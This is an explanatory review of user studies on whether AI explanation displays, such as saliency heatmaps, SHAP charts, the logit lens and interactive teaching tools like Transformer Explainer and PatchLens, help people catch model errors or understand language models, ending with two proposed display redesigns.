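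In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM heatmaps on pictures of birds, they accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. The gap was wider for pictures of ordinary objects, where they accepted 70.8% of the correct predictions and 55.2% of the wrong ones.

In another task, participants saw heatmaps for four possible answers and had to choose the correct answer. When the model had classified the bird correctly, they succeeded 71.2% of the time, well above the 25% expected from guessing. When the model was wrong, they succeeded only 26.4% of the time, so the heatmaps were of almost no use for correcting its errors.

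Kim and colleagues attribute the first result to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. They may be right, but people may also accept most predictions from a computer, with or without a heatmap. The study had no comparison group without explanations to test this, because people shown a bird with no species name or heatmap would have had nothing to judge. The studies are therefore better evidence that heatmaps failed to help people notice errors than that heatmaps made people miss them.

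Participants were also willing to give up accuracy for explanations, even though the explanations had not helped them find errors. They said they would choose a model without explanations only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses, such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses, such as driving.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes the HIVE questionnaires for asking people for fine-grained ratings of vague concepts. Its criticisms mainly concern the studies of stored image patches, so they do little to weaken the results for heatmaps.

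### Comparison with meaningless explanations

Comparing real explanations with meaningless ones can separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of having any explanation. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) included such a placebo in an experiment with 796 online workers. Participants saw bar charts for two models that predicted the price of holiday rentals in New York, and chose the one they thought would be more accurate. One model was trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles, so the New York model was the right choice.

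Each bar was supposed to show how much one fact about a rental, such as its number of bedrooms, counted in the prediction. Some participants saw bars of random length. The others saw SHAP scores for a complicated model or the actual workings of one of two simpler models, ridge and lasso regression. The table gives the percentage of correct choices. In the longer version, the models used eight extra facts, most of them yes-or-no.

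| What the bars showed | Shorter version | Longer version | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% | 54.8% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| SHAP scores | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |

Overall, people did about seven percentage points better with SHAP charts than with random ones. But in the longer version, people who saw a faithful chart of the ridge model did 13.5 points worse than those who saw random bars. A faithful chart can evidently lead to worse decisions than one that contains no information.

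The score of 60.2% for random bars looks odd, because random bars should not help people. Dinu and colleagues suggest that these participants ignored the bars and chose the model with the smaller error on the example shown. That strategy would have been right on five of the ten examples in the shorter version and six of the ten in the longer one, which is very close to the actual scores. If so, the ridge charts may have hurt performance by distracting people from a better clue. The comparison is less clean because the charts also described different underlying models, and bar charts may not have the same effect as heatmaps.

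There is some evidence that random highlighting affects trust. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe an experiment by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan in which people tried to spot fake reviews with a model's help. Highlighted words increased people's trust in the model's predictions, even when the researchers chose the words at random.

### Clinicians and a biased model

The participants in most of these experiments knew little about the subject and had little at stake. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read descriptions of up to nine patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

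For six of the patients, the clinicians also saw an AI model's predictions. Three sets of predictions came from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased model, such as one that predicted pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 points with them. Clinicians using the biased model were therefore about two points more accurate with heatmaps, but that difference could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval, −2.7 to 7.2 points).

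Some of these heatmaps highlighted areas that had nothing to do with the diagnosis, such as low-density bones in older patients. This should have been a warning, but most of the clinicians did not act on it. They may not have known that a model could be biased in this way, or they may have assumed it had detected something they had missed.

The biased predictions caused the damage in this experiment, and there is no sign that the heatmaps made it worse. The lesson for hospitals is that they cannot rely on heatmaps to protect patients from a faulty model. However, the clinicians worked from written cases in an online survey and might be more careful with real patients.

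### Experiments in which heatmaps helped

In 2024, Julian Senoner and colleagues published two experiments in which heatmaps improved people's decisions. In one, workers at an electronics factory made 9,600 judgements about whether products had defects. In the other, radiologists made 5,650 judgements about whether chest X-rays showed lung lesions. All participants saw an AI model's predictions, but only some also saw heatmaps.

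Heatmaps improved performance by 7.7 percentage points in the factory and 4.7 points among the radiologists. This is strong evidence because the participants were doing their usual kind of work and the comparison group saw the same predictions without heatmaps. According to *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, few other studies have tested explanations on experts doing realistic tasks.

An older experiment found that heatmaps could expose a bad model. In 2016, Marco Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies using photographs in which only the wolves were standing in snow. They showed ten of its predictions, including two errors, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. At first, 10 of the students trusted the model. After they saw pictures of the regions it had used, which were mostly snow, only 3 did. The number who mentioned snow as a possible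 clue rose from 12 to 25. The flaw was unusually obvious, and no comparison group took a second look without the pictures, but the change was large enough to suggest that the pictures helped.

Other results are less clear. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI model's predictions and to 88.5% when they also saw saliency maps, but the second increase was not significant. There was little room for improvement by then, and the surgeons always saw the maps last. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but its participants received only correct advice, so anything that made them more willing to follow the model would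 have improved their accuracy.

Studies disagree partly because they use different comparison groups. In a 2022 meta-analysis, Max Schemmer and colleagues found that people did better with AI predictions and explanations than with no help. But when they compared explained predictions with predictions alone, the explanations had no effect. A study that compares explained predictions with no help may therefore credit the explanation with a benefit that came from the prediction.

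*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that the evidence contradicts the claim that explanations help people trust AI systems appropriately. This is a reasonable judgement of the average explanation, but it does not fit the factory workers, whose heatmaps helped them make better decisions, or the students who stopped trusting a model that relied on snow.

### Judging heatmaps by whether people like them

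Many researchers who develop new explanation methods ask people how clear, convincing or useful the explanations are, but do not test whether people make better decisions with them. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* finds that studies of AI-written explanations have mainly measured qualities such as convincingness and ease of use. In one study, 56 participants rated the AI-written explanations as clearer and easier to use than the output of an established attribution method. The paper's own experiment also relied on people's ratings.

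Medical research has a similar problem. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* assessed 51 studies, of which only eight had a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, a survey, 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM heatmaps highly for understandability and trust. Another, an experiment with 118 people, compared three kinds of explanation, mainly on understanding, trust and satisfaction. High ratings matter because clinicians will not use a display they find confusing, but Kim and colleagues' participants accepted two thirds of the wrong predictions that came with Grad-CAM heatmaps of birds.

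Ratings of this kind measure plausibility, so heatmaps that match people's expectations score well. The students in Pruthi and colleagues' study rated the heatmaps that hid gender words at 2.67 and the ordinary ones at 3.00, so a developer relying on such ratings would have seen little wrong with the first group. People may also prefer maps with clean outlines, such as those from Guided Backpropagation, which barely changed when researchers randomised the whole network. Alqaraawi and colleagues chose their saliency method partly because people in a pilot study preferred maps that followed the contours of objects.

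Kim and colleagues scored each Grad-CAM heatmap by how well it covered the object in the picture, a common automatic measure of quality. The scores had almost no correlation with how confident people were in the prediction, and no meaningful relationship with which of the four answers they chose. A developer could therefore improve a method's score without making the method more useful to people.

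### Whether people can check the answer

The most plausible explanation for these mixed results is that heatmaps help when they make a prediction easier to check. If a heatmap marks one corner of a circuit board, a factory worker can check that corner for a scratch. The worker does not need to understand the model, and the heatmap does not need to show accurately how the model found the scratch. In the experiments with birds, by contrast, the highlighted feathers did not help people who could not identify the species. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld made this argument in 2023, after reviewing why explanations so often fail to improve decisions.

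*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports five studies in which a total of 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. When the maze was easy, explanations made little difference to how often people followed bad advice. When it was hard, people followed bad advice less often if the explanation made the suggested route quick to check, while explanations that were hard to follow helped less. People also checked more carefully when they could earn more money for a right answer. These results suggest that people accept wrong answers partly because they weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, and not only because the explanations impress them.

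Participants in an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* valued being able to check an AI system's verdicts. They judged the verdicts and could open the documents the system had based them on. Some also saw written explanations of either the verdict or the system's uncertainty, while others saw only a number for the uncertainty. Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as their most useful source, whether the system was right or wrong. Those who said they relied more on the AI tended to use the explanations more, and those who said they relied on it less tended to use the documents. These findings are self-reported, so they do not prove that reading the documents made anyone more accurate.

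People don't always check an answer when they can. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study could examine the X-rays themselves but still followed biased predictions. However, X-rays are difficult to read, and a coloured patch over part of a lung does not identify the disease. The radiologists who benefited from heatmaps had the simpler task of deciding whether a lesion was present. The studies also differ in their participants, models and types of heatmap, and only the maze studies directly varied how easy answers were to check, so ease of checking may not be the only reason for the different results.

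Checking a prediction is also different from checking an explanation. Anyone can read the film review that contains "what a waste of time" and confirm that it is negative, but that doesn't show that the model relied on "waste". The wolf classifier's pictures helped because people could see that snow was a bad reason, whether or not the prediction was correct. Pruthi and colleagues' students had no such clue, because the penalised model's heatmaps highlighted only sensible words.

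## Which displays and exercises improve understanding

Each heatmap in those experiments came with a single prediction, whereas teaching tools are meant to help people learn how a kind of model works, usually by letting them change its input and observe the result. There is some evidence that this succeeds.

### Transformer Explainer

Transformer Explainer is an open-source website that runs GPT-2 in the user's browser. People type in text, follow its tokens through a diagram of the model, and open parts of the diagram to see the arithmetic, including the attention weights of individual heads. The diagram ends with the probabilities of possible next tokens. A slider changes the temperature, which is the number the model divides its final scores by before applying softmax. If only two tokens are possible and they score 2 and 1, their probabilities are 73% and 27% at a temperature of 1, and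 88% and 12% at a temperature of 0.5.

Cho, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Explainer*, compared the website with two popular ways of learning the same material, an illustrated blog post about GPT-2 and a series of videos. They randomly assigned 90 online participants, who all said they knew little about generative AI, to one of the three. They cut anything outside six learning objectives from the post and the videos. Participants studied for up to 45 minutes, then took a seven-question multiple-choice quiz without access to the material. The questions covered, for example, what queries, keys and values do, and why a model has more than one attention head.

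Website users answered 73.3% of the questions correctly, about five out of seven, and scored significantly higher than both the blog readers and the video viewers (p = 0.021 for each comparison). They also rated their own understanding higher than the blog readers did. The video viewers rated theirs about as high as the website users did, despite scoring lower. One video viewer rated their understanding 4 out of 5 but said of the quiz, "I didn't really remember the details."

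An interactive picture can evidently teach beginners something they can demonstrate in a test, though the experiment has limits. Cho and colleagues excluded 38 of the original 128 participants, mainly for signs that they had not engaged with the material, and exclusions after random assignment can make groups less comparable. They also tested only whether the website was better. Testing for a difference in either direction would roughly double the p-values, to about 0.04. The quiz came straight after the lesson, so it did not measure how much people would remember a week later.

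Most of the questions were about the parts of a transformer. Someone could answer all of those correctly and still think an attention heatmap shows which words caused a prediction. One website user praised the sliders for controlling "how much creativity I want it to have", although they change only the choice among possible next tokens.

### Interactive articles and static pages

Interactive teaching did less well in a larger experiment. Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Like a Scientist*, assigned 605 people to one of four topics and gave them an interactive article, a PDF of the same article, or no tutorial. The article on language models let people blank out a word in a sentence and see which words a model would put there. Participants answered multiple-choice questions before and after about realistic cases, including questions on what had gone wrong with an AI system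 and how to fix it.

The interactive groups improved on the three topics that concerned fairness, diversity and data. Scores on language models fell somewhat in all three groups, but people who used the interactive article on that topic raised their ratings of their own AI literacy by 0.21 points, from 3.56 to 3.77 out of 5, and those who read the PDF raised theirs by 0.15.

Scores also fell among people who had no tutorial, so the combination of falling scores and rising confidence may not be a sign of false understanding. The researchers used new questions the second time, and those may have been harder. Zhao and colleagues suggest that language models are less intuitive than the other topics, but that does not explain why people who had read nothing got worse. The questions also tested people's judgement about harms more than their knowledge of how a language model works.

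Across all four topics, the three groups' final scores did not differ significantly after the researchers adjusted for earlier scores. On questions about topics they had not studied, people who used interactive articles did better than people without a tutorial. But they did not do significantly better on those questions than people who read the PDF, so interactivity alone does not guarantee better learning.

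### The logit lens

Transformer Explainer mainly teaches how a transformer is built. Other tools are designed to show how a prediction develops from layer to layer, often with a 2020 method called the logit lens.

To make a prediction, a transformer multiplies the final vector at a position by a learned matrix. This gives a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same steps to vectors from earlier layers, to estimate what the model would predict if it stopped there. Suppose a vector has two numbers, the scores for "Rome" and "Paris". If the vector is (1.5, 1) after layer 10, the logit lens gives "Rome" a probability of 62%. If later layers change the vector to (1, 4), "Paris" gets 95%.

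Researchers usually draw the results as a grid, with a column for each token in the text, a row for each layer, and the top-ranked token in each cell. The rows for early layers can be misleading, even though the words in them look easy to read. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that the top tokens in these rows are mostly uncommon ones, probably because the final matrix cannot decode early vectors properly.

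The tuned lens reduces this problem by learning a correction for each layer that brings its prediction as close as possible to the model's final one. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that this correction may hide intermediate steps and make a layer's prediction look too much like the final answer. It adds that both lenses are better at showing what a model is likely to predict than what it is computing.

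*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop in which thirteen philosophy graduate students used the logit lens on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The results appeared as heatmaps, which ten of the students said they were at most slightly familiar with. Even so, nine of the ten who completed the exercise found something potentially interesting. One student looked for gender stereotypes with a prompt that listed pairs such as "king: queen" and "actor: actress" and ended in "pilot:". "Steward" ranked highly in the middle layers, but the model output "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student was unsure how to draw general conclusions from this, which is sensible because it was only one prompt.

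Most of the students said they understood more about how language models produce text. Some became more confident in explaining it, while those who had been most confident at the start became less so. One wrote, "I am now more aware of how confused I am". Because these students were also making competent observations, Lincroft and colleagues think they had become more realistic. That is plausible, but people who give the highest ratings in a group often give lower ones the second time anyway, and the workshop did not test what the students knew.

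### PatchLens and its inconclusive trial

Several students had wanted to change the model's internal values as well as look at them, so the researchers built PatchLens, a website that displays the logit lens as a grid of words. Users can do activation patching by dragging a cell from one prompt's grid to another's. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, dragging one cell is enough to change the output so that it places the Colosseum in Paris. Ten other philosophy students tried a first version and found it hard to use without outside help, so the researchers added more guidance.

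They then ran a trial with 61 people who had no formal background in AI. 32 of them used PatchLens and 29 used Transformer Explainer, and then everyone answered 13 questions about how language models produce text. PatchLens users averaged 7.44 correct answers and Transformer Explainer users averaged 8.66, a difference of 1.22. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.78 fewer correct answers for PatchLens users to 0.34 more.

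That interval includes zero, so the trial did not detect a difference between the tools. The result is compatible with the tools teaching equally well, but also with Transformer Explainer users getting nearly three more answers right. A large advantage for PatchLens is unlikely, because the end of the interval most favourable to it is only a third of a question.

The trial was too small to settle the matter. It had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2.20 questions. If the true difference were 1.22, the chance would be about one in three, and raising it to 80% would take about 200 people. One question also used the term "weights", which the PatchLens tutorial did not cover, and leaving that question out reduces the gap to 0.91. Because nobody took the test beforehand and every participant used a tool, the trial cannot show how much participants learned from either tool.

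The two groups differed much more in what they did with the tools. Of the 32 PatchLens users, 21 wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of the 29 Transformer Explainer users. Many of the 21 adapted questions from the tutorial. One, for example, entered "What is my mother's name again? I told you yesterday" to check whether the model knows anything outside the prompt. The difference between the groups is probably due more to the tutorial than to greater curiosity, because PatchLens suggested that people try their own prompts, while Transformer Explainer opened with a ready-made example.

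Writing prompts did not lead to higher scores. PatchLens users rated their ability to explain the material higher than Transformer Explainer users did (3.45 versus 3.30 out of 5) but answered fewer questions correctly (57% versus 67%). Both differences could be due to chance, so this is at most a hint that PatchLens raised confidence more than knowledge.

### Predicting and experimenting

Another way to correct overconfidence is to have people predict a model's output and then show them how well they did. In Chromik and colleagues' study, participants rated their understanding lower after seeing their scores, though they may not have understood the model any better.

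Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, used prediction as a training exercise. They showed 200 people line charts and asked whether a simulated AI would put each one in class A or class B. A heatmap on each chart highlighted the stretch that had supposedly determined the AI's answer. The highlighting overlapped with the stretch that really mattered by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. People saw the right answer after each of 20 practice guesses, then made 20 more guesses without feedback.

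People predicted less accurately with 70% or 55% overlap than with fully correct heatmaps. Even with fully correct heatmaps, only some people did much better than chance. Some people who predicted well still described the wrong pattern when the researchers asked what the AI had used, so a good score does not prove that someone understood the rule. Self-ratings were related to accuracy only in the group with fully correct heatmaps. Practice with feedback therefore did not reliably teach people to judge their own understanding. Baer and colleagues gave everyone feedback, so they could not measure how much it helped.

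Letting people intervene makes sense because they can test for themselves whether a word affected a prediction, but the evidence that it improves learning is only indirect. Transformer Explainer differs from a blog post in many ways besides its controls. Its users did relatively badly on the quiz question about feed-forward blocks, the only topic without its own interactive display, but that topic may be harder. A cleaner experiment would give two groups the same tool and disable the controls for one.

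Controls also take time to learn. In the PatchLens trial, about a third of PatchLens users said the interface was hard to operate, compared with 10% of Transformer Explainer users. More Transformer Explainer users complained about technical terms and missing background knowledge (45%, compared with 10% of PatchLens users).

### Stating what a display cannot answer

The easiest displays to read may also be easy to over-interpret. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested 200 people on four kinds of explanation for medical predictions. One was a chart of how much each factor mattered to a model overall. About 68% of people understood what it showed, but fewer than 40% recognised that it did not show how much a factor had influenced a particular patient's result. Those who misread it were more confident than those who recognised its limits.

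In their interviews about credit-card decisions, Xuan and colleagues found that people invented assumptions to answer questions when a display didn't have enough information. They then built Explanation Navigator, a chatbot for correcting such mistakes, which they presented in September 2026. When someone asks a question, the chatbot checks whether the display has enough information to answer it. If not, it explains why and offers a different explanation that does.

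The chatbot study had 316 participants. Some saw a SHAP chart, and others saw a set of curves showing how an applicant's predicted score would change if one fact about the applicant changed and the rest stayed the same. People in the chatbot groups asked the chatbot at least five questions about each of two applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about new applicants without the chatbot. The display did not contain the answer to six of these questions, so the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often people chose that response.

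| What people had used beforehand | SHAP chart | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| The display with a short description | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| A chatbot that explained the display's limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| A chatbot that also offered another explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

People also did better on the questions they could answer from the display, so they had not simply learned to answer "cannot tell" every time. For the SHAP chart, accuracy on those questions rose from 67.6% with the display alone to 80.4% with the full chatbot. Extra time may explain part of the improvement, since the chatbot groups spent about six minutes longer on the study. The test came immediately afterwards, so it did not measure whether the improvement lasted.

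The chatbot explained the limits in reply to people's own questions, so a printed note might help less. *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (Beretta and Rinzivillo, 2026) argues, without offering data, that people may skip notes labelled "limitations" because reading them causes anxiety. Stating limits can also make a display less appealing. People rated the SHAP chart as less detailed when the chatbot only explained the chart's limits, but not when it also offered another explanation.

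### Pairing explanations

*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) recommends pairing displays so that people can use each one to answer a question they might wrongly try to answer with the other. In its example, a chart shows cholesterol as the biggest factor in a patient's predicted risk of a heart attack, and the patient might conclude that lowering cholesterol is enough. A second display, showing the smallest changes that would alter the prediction, might instead list lower blood pressure and more exercise. On its own, this second display could make cholesterol seem unimportant. The two displays should have enough in common for people to connect them, but should not repeat the same information.

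The 2025 paper did not test this idea with people. The Explanation Navigator trial tested it only in part, because the chatbot always explained the first display's limits before offering another one. The earlier interviews suggest that explaining those limits first matters. One participant wrongly used the curves to judge how important different facts were, then found a SHAP chart that seemed to match and took it as confirmation that the curves could be read that way.

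### Two redesigned displays

The designs below illustrate these remedies with an attention heatmap for a transformer that rates film reviews from 0 to 1 and a loss curve for a small language model like Willison's. Nobody has tested these designs.

| | Attention heatmap | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "How one attention head mixed these words (layer 5, head 3)" | "Average error in predicting the next token" |
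| Scale | The same colours for weights from 0 to 1 on every heatmap, with each weight printed below its token | A vertical axis from 0, with labels at 10.82 ("even guess among 50,257 tokens"), 3.5 ("among 33") and 2.2 ("among 9") |
| Note | "These colours cannot tell you whether a word changed the rating. Delete it to find out." | "This curve cannot tell you how well the model writes. Move the marker to read samples." |
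| Paired display | Bars showing how much the rating changes when each word is deleted | Five random samples of the model's writing at the chosen step, and its scores on three named tasks |
| Controls | Delete or replace words; choose another head | Move the marker; switch between ordinary and logarithmic steps; turn smoothing off |
| Check question | "Would the rating rise above 0.5 if you deleted 'waste'?" | "Can the model write a coherent speech when its loss is 3.25?" |
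| Possible answers | "Yes", "No", "Cannot tell from the colours" | "Yes", "No", "Cannot tell from the curve" |

In both cases, people would answer the check question before they could see the paired display or use the controls. The correct answer is "cannot tell". People would then delete "waste" or move the marker and see what happened. Some other questions should be answerable from the original display, so that people don't learn to choose "cannot tell" automatically. For example, people can use the heatmap to find which word received the largest weight in that head, or a validation curve to find whether the model predicted held-out text better at step 4,000 than at step 1,000.

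The heatmap keeps the first token even if it is an attention sink, so "waste" stays pale when the head gives it almost no weight. People can delete several words at once, since any one of them might be enough to keep the rating low. They can also replace a word, because deleting it may leave an odd sentence that changes the rating for other reasons. After some practice, they could predict the ratings of ten new reviews and see their score. PatchLens users had trouble with their interface, so beginners should probably start with only the delete control.

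The display should plot training and validation loss as separate lines, and show writing samples from copies of the model saved at regular steps. It should choose the samples at random, so that a developer cannot pick the best ones, and use the same temperature throughout, because changing it alters the writing without any further training. The task scores are needed because the loss is an average over all tokens, which can hide a large change in one ability. They should stay visible beside the samples, because fluent writing could lead people to overestimate the model.
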